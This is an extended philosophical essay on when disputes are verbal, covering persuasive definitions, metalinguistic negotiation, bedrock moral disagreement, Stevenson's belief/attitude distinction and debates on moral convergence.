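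It is also not always clear that the parties share a concept. Rawls describes the concept of justice by its role of settling how institutions should balance people's claims. Cohen denies that this is what justice is for, so anyone who uses Rawls's description to show that the two are discussing the same thing has already sided with Rawls.

The distinction is most useful when people need a single conception to fill a role. A country can have only one income tax at a time, so if Marta and Owen want different conceptions of freedom to guide it, they can't simply each keep their own. Even if they stopped using the word "freedom", they would still have to set the tax rate.

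## When the choice of a word is worth arguing about

Marta and Owen could set a tax rate without using the word "freedom", but a judge can't ignore a word that appears in a statute. Where torture is a crime, a court has to decide whether an interrogator tortured a prisoner, even if everybody in the courtroom agrees about what he did. The lawyers are then arguing about what counts as "torture", and whether the interrogator goes to prison may depend on the answer.

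López de Sa, in *Significant Verbal Disputes and So-Called "Metalinguistic Negotiations"*, calls such arguments significant verbal disputes. His examples, which include "marriage", come from Chalmers. Two officials may agree about how two women have lived together for thirty years and still disagree about whether "marriage" in the pension rules covers the couple. If it doesn't, the survivor may be denied a widow's pension.

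Words can also matter in this way where no law mentions them. Calling something "torture" or "terrorism" condemns it, and saying that it serves "freedom" or "the common good" praises it. Chalmers says that a philosopher can separate the senses of such a word, but that in politics it matters a great deal which acts the community counts as torture. Likewise, a councillor who persuades the town that a swimming pool serves the common good makes the town much more likely to build it.

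López de Sa notes that almost any verbal dispute could become significant. If aliens took over the world and killed everyone who drank from a martini glass, we would care what counts as a martini glass. So whether an argument about a word is idle depends on what people do with the word as well as what it means.

He also separates the question of which concepts we need from the question of which concept a particular word should express. Some philosophers think we need two concepts of gender, one for a social class and one for a person's identity. If they are right, we still have to decide which of the two, if either, "woman" should express. Similarly, Marta and Owen could agree that a country needs one concept for the absence of legal restraints and another for having real opportunities, but still argue about which concept "freedom" should express in the constitution.

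### Persuasive definitions

People can change what others admire by redefining a word of praise. Stevenson (1938) named this practice in *Persuasive Definitions*. He thought that many words have both a descriptive meaning, which is the set of features they attribute to a thing, and an emotive meaning, which is the approval or disapproval they express and arouse. A persuasive definition changes a word's descriptive meaning and leaves its emotive meaning largely unchanged.

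Stevenson imagines a community where "culture" at first means only being widely read and knowing the arts. People admire these qualities, so the word becomes a compliment. Then a speaker who thinks reading is overrated and cares more about imaginative sensitivity announces that imaginative sensitivity is the true meaning of "culture". He isn't reporting how anybody uses the word, but if his listeners accept the definition, they will start to admire imaginative people the way they used to admire well-read ones.

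ICAR's *Persuasive Definition* quotes a fuller account in which Stevenson says people may redefine words this way "consciously or unconsciously". He adds that the new definition usually gives a vague word a more precise meaning within the range its ordinary use allows. This helps explain why listeners miss the change, since the speaker seems only to be clarifying a word they already use.

Suppose the people of a town approve of "the common good", by which they mean clean water, fair courts and the public park. A candidate for mayor tells them that the true common good is a growing economy. After they get used to this idea, she proposes selling the park to a factory, and some of them feel that this is what they wanted all along. Without the phrase, she would have had to say that growth matters more than the park, and they would have asked why. Berlin's ruler does something similar with "freedom"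 when he tells people that their real selves chose what he is forcing them to do.

A persuasive definition need not be a trick. The candidate could argue that the town can't pay for water and courts unless its economy grows, which would be a reason to value growth for the sake of things the voters already value. The fault lies in transferring approval from one meaning to another without giving a reason. Voters can correct this by using subscripts and asking why common good2 (growth) deserves the approval they gave to common good1 (water, courts and the park).

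Many philosophers reject Stevenson's view that approval is part of what a word means. Oya, who translated the essay into Spanish, points out that the idea of a persuasive definition doesn't depend on that view. It requires only that a word can keep its evaluative force when its factual meaning changes. A word can also lose that force. If a government calls every new tax "freedom", people may start to distrust the word.

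### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

A persuasive definition meets resistance when somebody answers, "No, the common good is the park." Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, have a theory of such exchanges. In a *metalinguistic negotiation*, people use a word in conflicting ways, and by doing so put forward rival views about how they ought to use it. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. They both taste it, and Oscar says that it's spicy. Callie says that it's not spicy at all. They agree about how hot it tastes. Plunkett and Sundell explain the exchange like this:

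1. Oscar and Callie have different thresholds for "spicy", so in this conversation they mean different things by it.
2. Each of them says something true by his or her own threshold, and the two claims are compatible.
3. By calling the chili spicy, Oscar also conveys that they should use the word in a way that covers this chili. By denying it, Callie conveys that they shouldn't.
4. They can't do both, so they disagree.

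They bother to argue because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everybody calls a dish spicy. If Callie accepts the word, she will find it harder to add more pepper.

Step 3 relies on the fact that people often convey more than their words literally mean. Suppose one student says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom," and another replies that there are two. On a common theory of number words, "one proton" literally means "at least one proton", so the first student's sentence is literally true. The students still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute *canonical* if the speakers' claims conflict in their literal meanings. The students' dispute is non-canonical, and so is Oscar and Callie's.

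They apply the same account to an argument about waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning. One speaker calls it torture, following the United Nations definition of torture as severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish someone or get information. Another denies that it is torture, following a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to a significant body function. Each may be right by his own definition, but in a debate about how to treat prisoners, the choice of definition is itself a serious moral question.

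Plunkett and Sundell use *conceptual ethics* for questions about which concepts we should use and what our words should mean. These include what López de Sa calls terminological ethics, the question of which concept a word should express. Not every argument about a word belongs to conceptual ethics. The later paper *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell 2023) distinguishes negotiations over how to use a word from disputes about how people in fact use it. Guido and Fozzy disagreed about how people use "billion", but Yahya and Nadia are probably negotiating if they go on arguing about Pluto.

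The theory also explains why sensible people keep up arguments that look empty. Thomasson (2016), in *Metaphysical Disputes and Metalinguistic Negotiation*, describes a problem for Hirsch's charitable interpretation of philosophers, on which each speaks truly in his or her own language. Their claims are then true but trivial, and we cannot explain why anyone would make them. If they are negotiating, they have a reason to speak, because they are recommending a way of using a word. Ruth, who said that the state exists to protect people, may likewise want citizens to call protection the purpose of the state so that they will remember what would release them from their duty to obey.

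### The missionary and the cannibals

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known argument that people who disagree must share a meaning. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that their word "good", like his, is a general term of praise. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle. They apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. (Plunkett and Sundell discuss the story for its influence, and reject its stereotypes.)

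Hare argues that if the meaning of "good" depended on which people it applied to, the missionary and the cannibals would mean different things by it, and they would not be disagreeing when the missionary denied that a scalp-hunter was good. But they plainly are disagreeing. Hare concludes that "good" means the same for both sides because both use it to commend.

Plunkett and Sundell think this conclusion is hasty. Suppose "good" means something like "gentle" to the missionary and something like "brave in war" to the cannibals. Each side could then say something true. But by using the word as they do, they would also be recommending qualities to praise and imitate, and those recommendations conflict. So their disagreement doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

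But people can disagree without ever speaking to each other, and a negotiation seems to need a conversation. Plunkett and Sundell answer with the example of Bob and Chris, who live on different planets. By "morally right", Bob means whatever produces the most happiness, and Chris means whatever accords with Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on a rule that one couldn't will everybody to follow. Before they meet, each thinks his own concept should guide how people treat one another, so their views already conflict. When they meet, they can express that conflict by arguing about the words "morally right". Similarly, Aristotle and Hobbes, who lived about two thousand years apart, could disagree about which concept of the good life should guide a city even if they had different concepts of it.

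Plunkett and Sundell concede one point to Hare. People negotiating about a word have to ask how they *should* use it, and if the word is "should", or another word just as basic, they can't ask this without using the idea they are arguing about. Hare's argument therefore has some force if "good" is basic and means good in general, and less if it means morally good. This resembles Chalmers's view that the moral "ought" may be too basic for subscripts. "Freedom" and "the common good" are easier to negotiate about, since we can ask how we should use these words without relying on the ideas in dispute.

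### Why we might need shared meanings

In *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh defend the older view that people in moral and legal disputes usually share the meanings of their words. They name the two speakers in the waterboarding example Anne and Ben, and Anne follows the United Nations.

They first turn Plunkett and Sundell's reasoning against them. Plunkett and Sundell take the fact that Anne and Ben apply "torture" to different cases as evidence that they mean different things by it. But Anne and Ben probably also differ about what the word is for. She may think it is for marking treatment that offends human dignity, while he may think it is for marking the point where public safety no longer excuses an interrogator. If so, they have different purposes in mind and aren't disagreeing about which definition serves a given purpose best, so the negotiation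 has the same fault as the original dispute.

The objection is strongest when the speakers, like Bob and Chris, have only a word in common. It is weaker when people have to write a single rule. If Anne and Ben are drafting a manual for interrogators, and she wants the page headed "Torture" to include waterboarding while he wants to leave it out, they can't both succeed, whatever each thinks the word is for. Schroeter and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They say that if a shared setting can determine what Anne and Ben are negotiating about, it could just as well determine what "torture" means for both. That may be true for lawyers in one country, but it seems unlikely for "the common good", since voters have no court to rule on what the phrase means.

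Schroeter and colleagues argue mainly from how people correct themselves. Suppose Ben declared that torture is giving candy to prisoners. If his own use of the word fixed its meaning, he would be right, and nobody could correct him. Real speakers don't treat their definitions like this. If Ben changed his mind about waterboarding after learning what it does to people, he would say he had been wrong about torture, not that he had started using the word differently. As a lawyer, he would also have to defend his definition with statutes, precedents and the standards of civilised societies. He and Anne act as if they were investigating one thing that neither fully understands. Schroeter and colleagues conclude that we should assume a shared meaning unless we have a good reason not to.

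Plunkett and Sundell can accept part of this, because they don't claim that people in such disputes always mean different things, only that disagreement alone can't prove they mean the same thing. They also argue that people can be mistaken about how they ought to use a word. A biologist who calls the tomato a fruit and a chef who denies it may mean different things, but in a biology class the biologist's use is better, because it groups together things that belong together in nature. So Ben could discover that he had chosen a bad definition. But Schroeter and colleagues better explain how Ben himself would describe the discovery, since he would say he had learned something about torture.

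Both sides agree that some disputes are negotiations. Plunkett and Sundell describe a British and an American caterer writing a menu together. Each knows what "chips" means to the other, and they argue about whether to write that burgers come with chips. No theory should imply that they mean the same thing by the word, since they speak different dialects. Schroeter and colleagues reply that sensible caterers would soon stop arguing about "chips" and discuss how to avoid disappointing customers.

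They think the same goes for serious disputes in general. In 2021, US senators argued about the meaning of "infrastructure". Democrats called spending on education, health and care for the elderly "soft infrastructure", which let them bundle it with roads and bridges. Republicans rejected the term, which spared them from arguing directly against popular measures. Everybody knew the real question was whether to pass the measures. Schroeter and colleagues call the argument about the word disingenuous, and say more honest senators would quickly have turned to the merits of the measures.

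Plunkett and Sundell offer a reason people might keep using the word. A speaker at a rally or on the radio addresses thousands of people who already have feelings about words like "freedom", and it's hard to win them over without using those feelings. The two explanations fit together, since a word is often worth fighting over in public because it lets a speaker skip the argument about merits. The senators also needed to have that argument before a vote.

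### Arguments about value that aren't about words

In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques (2017) argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about value. She criticizes a paper in which Sundell treats arguments about beauty and taste as negotiations over words that work like "tall". She conjectures that her conclusion extends to other kinds of value.

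To show that negotiation isn't sufficient, she imagines a sexist and ignorant art critic who has always refused to praise a certain painter. The painter seduces him, and he now writes that her work is beautiful. It is, but his reasons for using the word have nothing to do with the painting. If the meaning of "beautiful" doesn't require any aesthetic standard, he could argue about how to use the word without raising an aesthetic question. A minister could do the same with "the common good" by insisting that it covers a new motorway so that his brother would get the contract. He would be negotiating about the phrase without disagreeing with anybody about what is good for the country.

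Plunkett and Sundell distinguish what a dispute is about from why people have it. Martha and George may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together, but their argument is still about Subarus. So Plunkett and Sundell can say that the critic really is negotiating about "beautiful", but from a bad motive. That reply is consistent, but it grants Marques her point, because then we can't tell from the fact that people are negotiating whether anyone is discussing beauty.

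Marques argues that negotiation isn't necessary, starting with two people who agree about all the formal features of a painting but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They may never have talked to each other and may have no views about the word "beautiful". She cites experiments by Liao, McNally and Meskin (2016), who found that words like "beautiful" don't behave like "tall" or "long". People need a context to judge whether something is tall, but they can judge a statue beautiful by a more stable standard they bring with them. This is evidence against treating "beautiful" like "tall", but it doesn't show what people are doing when they argue about beauty.

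Plunkett and Sundell could treat Marques's two viewers like Bob and Chris, whose concepts conflicted before they met. But Marques is right that people can disagree about value without having a view on any word. Clara and Hugo still disagreed about whether the state may fine a man for wasting his talents after they stopped using "exists to", and we can explain that disagreement without a theory of negotiation.

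Other critics doubt that negotiation is as common as Plunkett and Sundell suggest. According to *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023), Plunkett and Sundell's view implies that speakers don't know what they are saying, and they haven't explained why. Their earlier answer was that ordinary speakers have no clear sense of whether they convey something through literal meaning or in some other way. Oscar knows that he disagrees with Callie and that the disagreement bears on the seasoning, and he doesn't need to know more. This answer works well for cooks but is less convincing for people who have thought hard about freedom for years and insist that they aren't discussing a word.

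Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about value are negotiations, but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell reverse the order of justification. He says that, on their account, speakers work out the best use of a term from the social role it already has. To illustrate the worry, suppose a town gives a medal to anybody it calls a hero. The medal explains why people fight over the word, but we need to know who deserves a medal before we can say how to use the word.

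### What would change if the other side's use prevailed?

To decide whether a word is worth arguing about, we can imagine that everyone adopts the other side's use of it tomorrow, while all other facts stay the same, and ask what would be different a year later. This differs from James's question of what practical difference it would make if one side were right, because whose use of the word prevails can matter even when both sides are right.

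Suppose the town's charter lets the council spend a reserve fund only "for the common good". The councillor who wants street lights uses the phrase for things everybody needs, and her colleague, who wants the pool, uses it for anything that makes life in the town better. Each knows what the other means. The council can pay for the pool from the fund, and next year for a concert hall, only if his use prevails. Without the charter, the same argument would affect only which project sounds more public-spirited.

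We can apply the test to several disputes at once.

| Dispute | What would change if the other side's use prevailed | What to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the man goes round the squirrel | The campers would describe the chase differently. | Nothing |
| Whether Pluto is a planet | Textbooks would list a different number of planets. | The word, if anyone cares about the textbooks |
| Whether waterboarding is torture | Interrogators might escape punishment. | The word in the statute, and how to treat prisoners |
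| Whether the pool serves "the common good", under the charter | The council could spend the fund on it. | The phrase in the charter, and whether to build the pool |
| Whether a tax makes people "freer", in an election | Voters might look more kindly on the tax. | The tax |

Whether the choice of a word is worth arguing about depends on how far the new use would spread. Plunkett and Sundell note that negotiations vary in their audience and in the scope of their claims. Oscar needs Callie to accept his use of "spicy" only until the chili is ready, whereas the councillors are choosing a use that would bind future councils. A person can therefore reasonably accept someone else's use of a word for an evening but oppose that use in a charter.

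It also helps to ask whether people could get the same result without the word. The councillors could amend the charter to list what the fund may pay for, and vote on the pool itself. A judge can't rewrite the statute, so she has to decide what "torture" covers. Nobody has to settle what "freedom" means in an election, so Marta and Owen would do better to tell voters who will pay the tax and what the schools will do with the money.

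The test shows what is at stake, but not which side deserves to win. A great deal would change if the motorway minister's use of "the common good" prevailed, since his brother would get rich. His opponents should ask him why a road the country doesn't need counts as part of the common good. If he can't answer without mentioning the contract, they have no reason to accept his use of the phrase.

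## Disagreement about ends that no definition removes

Even if the councillors took "the common good" out of the town's charter, they would still have to vote on the pool. They might vote differently because they disagree about how many children would use it, and a survey could resolve that. No survey would settle Clara and Hugo's disagreement over the concert tax, which they can't state without the word "may".

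### When the moral words run out

Chalmers describes a similar dispute between a Kantian and a consequentialist, who thinks only the consequences of an act make it right. Suppose a town promised a farmer that it would never build on the meadow beside his house, and the meadow turns out to be the best site for a clinic. The Kantian says building there would be wrong, and the consequentialist says it would be right. They agree about what the town promised, how many patients the clinic would save and how upset the farmer would be.

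Using the method of elimination, they give up the word "right". They call an act right1 if it follows a rule that everybody could follow, and right2 if it saves the most lives. Both now accept that keeping the promise is right1 and that building the clinic is right2. They may still disagree about whether people always ought to do what is right1, but "ought" is so close in meaning to "right" that they have made little progress. So they replace it with ought1 and ought2, and agree again. Once they have given up "duty", "should" and every other moral word, they can't state any disagreement, but one of them will still vote for the clinic and the other against it.

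Yahya and Nadia may also have nothing left to say once they give up the word "planet", which suggests they were arguing about a word. Chalmers draws the opposite conclusion about the Kantian and the consequentialist. He thinks they still disagree but have run out of words for saying so. He admits that the two kinds of case have a similar structure. Eliminating the disputed word can't tell them apart on its own, so at first he relies on intuition.

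Chalmers considers two people who agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a car. A bystander who knew what they knew would have nothing more to find out about the vehicle. But a third councillor who knew every fact about the clinic would still have to decide how to vote, and might still wonder which of her colleagues was right. The philosopher G. E. Moore built a general argument on this kind of doubt. As Stevenson retells it in *Facts and Values* (1963), we can still ask whether a thing is good whatever science could establish about it, so "good" can't be just another name for the facts science establishes.

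Chalmers thinks such arguments can help show that we can't do without a family of concepts. Another sign that a concept is basic is that philosophers keep using it to analyse other concepts but can't analyse the concept itself. Neither sign is conclusive, because people may not have found the underlying disagreement yet.

A dispute is bedrock only with respect to a particular word. In Chalmers's example, "Mice are conscious" may be bedrock with respect to "conscious", but nobody thinks it is bedrock with respect to "mice". Likewise, a dispute over "Society ought to help its members flourish" may be bedrock with respect to "ought", even though we can restate what people mean by "society" and "flourish". Chalmers thinks we can seldom claim to have reached bedrock, so someone who says about freedom that you either see it or you don't has probably stopped explaining the word too early.

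The argument can also continue after the two sides reach a bedrock concept, one that we can't explain in simpler terms. Chalmers distinguishes such a concept from a claim that nobody can argue for. The consequentialist can ask the Kantian whether he would keep the promise if the clinic would save a thousand people a year. The Kantian can ask the consequentialist whether she would break any promise whenever doing so saved one more life than keeping it. Either of them might change their mind without learning a new meaning for any word.

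### Is any concept basic?

The idea of bedrock assumes that some disputes underlie others. We explain a dispute about murder by pointing to a dispute about what people ought to do, and Chalmers thinks the reverse explains nothing. Someone he calls a holist could reply that we can explain "ought" using "murder" just as well as "murder" using "ought". Our concepts would then form a web with no bottom layer, and people could start or stop restating a dispute wherever they liked.

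Chalmers has no conclusive answer. He argues that some families of words have a core, since restating a moral dispute about "murder" in terms of "ought" usually clarifies it and the reverse doesn't. He treats this as a promising working hypothesis. But the objection does little to help Clara and Hugo, because a holist can accept that no single moral word is basic and still hold that they can't state their dispute without some moral word. Philosophers who believe in bedrock also disagree about which word is basic. Some choose "ought", others choose "right" or "good", and a few would explain all three through particular virtues and vices.

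Moral subjectivists pose a more serious threat. Suppose that "right" just means "what I prefer". Then the Kantian and the consequentialist each truly report a preference, he for keeping the promise and she for building the clinic, and their dispute is verbal after all. Stevenson shows how odd this is with a simplified version of Hobbes's definition of "good". One person says, "This is good," and another denies it. By this definition, the first has said, "I desire this," and the second has replied, "That isn't so, for *I* don't." The two would think they disagreed only because they had confused their pronouns.

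Stevenson takes this as a reason to reject the definition, because people can sensibly disagree about what is good. He thinks such disagreement doesn't require a special moral fact, and that philosophers have overlooked this kind of disagreement.

### Belief and attitude

Two people disagree in *belief* when they believe things that can't both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged, as when doctors disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree in *attitude* when one favours a thing and the other opposes it or favours it less, so that both attitudes can't be satisfied, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Stevenson's example is two men who plan to have dinner together, when one wants to eat at a restaurant that the other dislikes.

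The men disagree only if they want to eat together. Otherwise they just have different tastes. Much of politics is like the shared dinner, because a town can't both build a clinic on a meadow and leave the meadow alone.

Stevenson also distinguishes disagreeing in attitude from disagreeing about attitudes. If two people argue about whether most voters will favour a tax, they disagree in belief, even if both would vote for it.

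His main example is a union that says workers ought to earn more and a company that says they ought not to. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living, or about what the company can afford. But the disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will say this is irrelevant, because it won't change anybody's mind about the present wage. The disagreement in attitude also determines when the argument ends. If the company agrees to the raise, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two sides never agreed about them. If they agree about all the facts and the company still refuses, neither side will think the dispute is settled.

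Changing people's beliefs often changes their attitudes. A child who learns that a live coal burns, for example, stops wanting to touch it. Stevenson thinks that science can therefore settle a dispute about value whenever shared beliefs would lead to shared attitudes. But two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic and overlook no evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He doesn't say how often this happens. He recommends assuming that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, because the assumption keeps people looking for facts, but he says that we have no good reason to think it true.

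This explains how a dispute can survive when the parties use a moral word in different senses. If one person calls a policy good and another calls it bad, the beliefs they express may be compatible, but they still have something to argue about because one supports the policy and the other opposes it. The explanation resembles the one that appeals to metalinguistic negotiation, except that the parties needn't care how anyone uses the word.

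A weakness of Stevenson's account is that it makes the Kantian and the consequentialist look much like the two men choosing a restaurant. A man who comes to like the food will say that his taste has changed, but a Kantian who came to support the clinic would probably say that he had been wrong about the promise. He might also worry beforehand that someone would talk him into it. Stevenson can reply that this worry is one more attitude, a wish to go on respecting promises. Whoever is right, the two will vote differently even if they agree on every definition.

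### Ends or means?

Lionel Robbins (1932) argues in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that scientific analysis can often help people who disagree about means. When their ends conflict, he sees only two outcomes, "thy blood or mine—or live and let live", depending on how much they care and how strong their opponents are.

Robbins imagines a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never sign the same report on whether it is moral to charge interest on loans, but they might agree unanimously on what happens when the state regulates the rate of interest, "or at any rate a majority report, with Lenin perhaps dissenting". Robbins says that when people disagree about the morality of interest there is no room for argument, provided that "we understand what we are talking about". He therefore allows that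 some of these disputes may be verbal, and the committee would have to clear those up before declaring itself deadlocked.

Robbins's "no room for argument" is too strong, even by his own account. He thinks economics can show people what they would have to give up for an end. A citizen who ranks equality above everything else might rank it lower once she learned this. That wouldn't prove her wrong, since he insists that economics is neutral between ends, but she would have changed her mind about an end because of new information. Economists can also show that two aims are incompatible. When conditions change at different speeds in different countries, a government can't keep both its prices and its exchange rate stable, and Robbins doubts that many people would notice this without economic analysis.

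Robbins also thinks that rival ends cause less trouble than people suppose. Many of the most pressing difficulties arise because the same person wants incompatible things. We want cheap goods as consumers and security as producers, and we call for fewer imports while also calling for more trade. Robbins compares this to a split personality. Before two people conclude that they have different ends, each could check whether his own are consistent.

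Friedman (1966) goes further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953. He judges that disagreements about economic policy among disinterested citizens in the West, especially in the United States, come mostly from different predictions rather than from different basic values, "differences about which men can ultimately only fight". His example is the minimum wage. Both sides, he says, want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise the wages of the poor without putting many of them out of work, while opponents predict that it will put so many out of work that poverty will increase. He thinks the same is true of tariffs and trade unions, and even largely of the choice between socialism and private enterprise.

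Friedman says that this claim is a factual judgment, which evidence could confirm or refute, but he supports it with examples and no data. He also limits it to *disinterested* citizens, which leaves out Stevenson's union and company. He admits that "living wage" is an ambiguous phrase. One person may mean enough to pay for food and rent, and another enough to raise three children and take a holiday. If so, the consensus Friedman finds is partly verbal, and the two would find that they disagree about ends as soon as a law had to set a figure.

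We could test Friedman's claim by giving both sides the same forecast and asking them to vote again. The result would probably depend on the topic, as it did in the study of podcast guests. He may be right about the minimum wage and wrong about schools or marriage, where people care about more than the outcomes an economist can predict.

### Dewey and Trotsky

People can share an end and still be bitterly divided. In February 1938 the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky published the essay *Their Morals and Ours*. The American philosopher John Dewey, who had recently led the commission that cleared Trotsky of the charges brought by Stalin's courts, answered it in the same magazine that August. According to Novack (1965), Trotsky wanted to reply, but other work prevented him.

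Trotsky held that only an end can justify a means, and that the end needs justifying too. For a Marxist, he wrote, an end is justified if it leads to greater human power over nature and to "the abolition of the power of man over man". Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, remarks that non-Marxists might accept this. He also agrees that consequences are the only basis for morality, and is as firm as Trotsky in rejecting moral rules that claim to rest on conscience or eternal truths. So the two men differed much less about ends than one might expect of a liberal philosopher and a Bolshevik.

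Dewey finds the trouble in the word "end" and in how Trotsky chose his means. An end can be the actual result of an action, or it can be what Dewey calls an *end-in-view*, the idea of a result that guides a person's actions as a plan guides a builder. Dewey thinks "the end justifies the means" got its bad name from people who let a sincere end-in-view justify what they did and never examined what their methods actually produced.

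Trotsky says that an act is permissible if it *really* leads to the liberation of mankind. Dewey replies that anyone who meant this would compare the results of all the possible means. Trotsky instead deduced his rule of conduct from the class struggle, which he called "the law of all laws". Dewey compares this to a physician who deduces the only way to be healthy from a favourite law of biology and stops examining patients. He allows that class struggle may be a means, but he wants evidence that it works. He also points out that there are many ways to conduct it, so even someone who believes in it must compare their results.

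Dewey thought that he and Trotsky shared an end and disagreed about how to discover the means to it. This is plausible, but Trotsky's formula is vague enough to hide a disagreement about ends. A party that takes over every factory has abolished the power of owners over workers, but it may have given officials at least as much power over them. A Bolshevik might call this a step towards abolishing the power of man over man, while a liberal might call it a step away. Since Trotsky never wrote his reply to Dewey, we can't tell how far the two would have agreed about particular cases.

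### Altruism and vitalism

Whether two ends seem to conflict can depend on how they are defined, as a recent exchange shows. Some admirers of Friedrich Nietzsche, who call their view vitalism, object to altruism because they think it spends resources on the weak and saps a society's strength and glory. Scott Alexander answered them in 2024 in *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines altruism as trying to increase happiness and decrease suffering across a society, and vitalism as trying to increase strength and decrease weakness across a society, where strength is the ability to achieve goals and, as a tie-breaker, to win wars.

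On these definitions, the two views usually recommend the same things. Healthy people are happier and stronger than sick people, and rich countries are happier and stronger than poor ones. Alexander applies this even to preventing malaria in Africa, which some vitalists call a waste. If it costs $4,000 to save a Kenyan child who later works for thirty years at $2,000 a year, the world economy gains $56,000. Other vitalists say that war makes a society stronger. Alexander treats this as a claim about means and thinks it is mostly false. The United States hasn't fought a war at home since 1945 and has produced the internet and the moon landing, while Iraq has fought about eight major wars and has achieved much less.

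Alexander accepts that pursuing happiness and pursuing strength lead to different choices in extreme cases. Someone who cared only about the amount of happiness might put everyone on a heroin drip, and someone who cared only about strength might tear down cathedrals to build tank factories. But vitalists also disagree with each other in such cases, since one wants tanks, another wants people to lift ever heavier weights, and a third wants billions of beautiful statues. He concludes that altruists and vitalists should be allies for now.

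In an invented example, a town can afford one of four policies. The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) for each of three ends.

| Policy | Most happiness | Most strength | Flourishing of the greatest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a common childhood disease | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Build a railway to a poor district | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Free the most gifted artists and scientists from tax, and cut hospitals to pay for it | 4 | 3 | 1 |
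| Give everybody a drug that makes them blissful and idle | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Leaving out the drug, the order is the same in the first two columns, with the cure first, the railway second and the tax exemption third. An altruist and a vitalist of Alexander's sort could therefore sit on the council for years without noticing that they had different ends, until somebody offered to sell the town the drug.

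The third column follows from another definition of vitalism. Nietzsche's admirers can object that he wanted the highest type of person to flourish, not the total strength of a society to increase. He attacked ordinary morality because he thought it held such people back. A vitalist who follows him can disagree with an altruist about everyday budgets, because they disagree about whom a society should serve. Alexander considered vitalists who care about beauty or overcoming challenges, but he still pictured them as trying to maximise something.

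"Vitalism" therefore needs subscripts to separate two senses of the word. Alexander is right that vitalism1, which aims at strength across a society, agrees with altruism in most ordinary cases, but his critics are right that vitalism2, which aims at the flourishing of the greatest people, often doesn't. Whether Nietzsche held vitalism2 is a question of interpretation that doesn't affect what the town should do.

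Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Vitalists of the second kind tend to think that only a few creative people can make great discoveries or build great industries. If they are right, and taxes stop these people, the tax exemption might lead to so many cures that an altruist would also rank it first. To find out whether the vitalist has a different end, we can ask whether he would still cut the hospitals for the sake of the exempt artists and scientists if they would never do anyone else any good. If he would, he and the altruist disagree about ends.

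### Would reflection bring people to the same ends?

Alexander is content to leave the deepest differences until humanity has run out of ordinary improvements to make. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen then in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good, and want to bring it about, if such AI made them rich and helped them to reflect. They expect some convergence, because much moral disagreement today rests on factual mistakes that better information would correct. But they think convergence on the ends themselves is unlikely.

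They give three reasons why the agreement we see today is weak evidence:

- Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any aim. One person may think that only pleasure matters and another that what matters is getting what you want, but both want hospitals. As technology improves, the best life by one standard might look like featureless bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy.
- People gain by conforming. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.
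- People have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction takes them far apart.

A note in *Convergence and Compromise* turns the walking comparison into a simple model, in which each person's view wanders at random from a common starting point. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection leaves them twice as far apart. On average, they are about 1.4 times (√2) as far from each other as either is from the start. The model has two dimensions only because the diagram does, as Moorhouse admitted to a reader. A bigger problem is that the model assumes the random wandering that makes views diverge. If good arguments pull everybody the same way, the walks aren't random, and people who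 start apart may end up together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument doesn't depend on the model. If there are moral facts, independent of what anyone thinks, they may strike most people as strange. People may refuse to learn them, or learn them and not care, much as people accept that they should give more to charity but don't. If there are no such facts, and what is good depends on what each person would want after reflection, then people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same view. Even two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones that nobody has had yet.

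One reply is that people have already converged a good deal. Michael Smith, a philosopher who defends moral realism, reminds sceptics that there are entrenched agreements as well as entrenched disagreements. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* answers that a historical trend towards agreement isn't enough to support realism, because we also need to know how the agreement came about. In the Mormon example, people agreed because a government threatened them, not because they had discovered anything. The trend itself is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who say they haven't checked the paper, cite a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over forty years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

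In a comment on a summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), OscarD offered a more hopeful view. OscarD argued that as people become richer and happier, they may have more time and energy for ethics. Most will never care much about moral truth, but a few will look for it, and over many generations their slow, steady influence could change society's direction. Moorhouse answered that ethics must compete with other uses of leisure, and pointed to the very rich. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. He also worried that false moral views might spread more easily than true ones. OscarD replied that the influence of truth-seekers would still work if truth made no difference to how well a view spreads, and would fail only if true views spread less easily.

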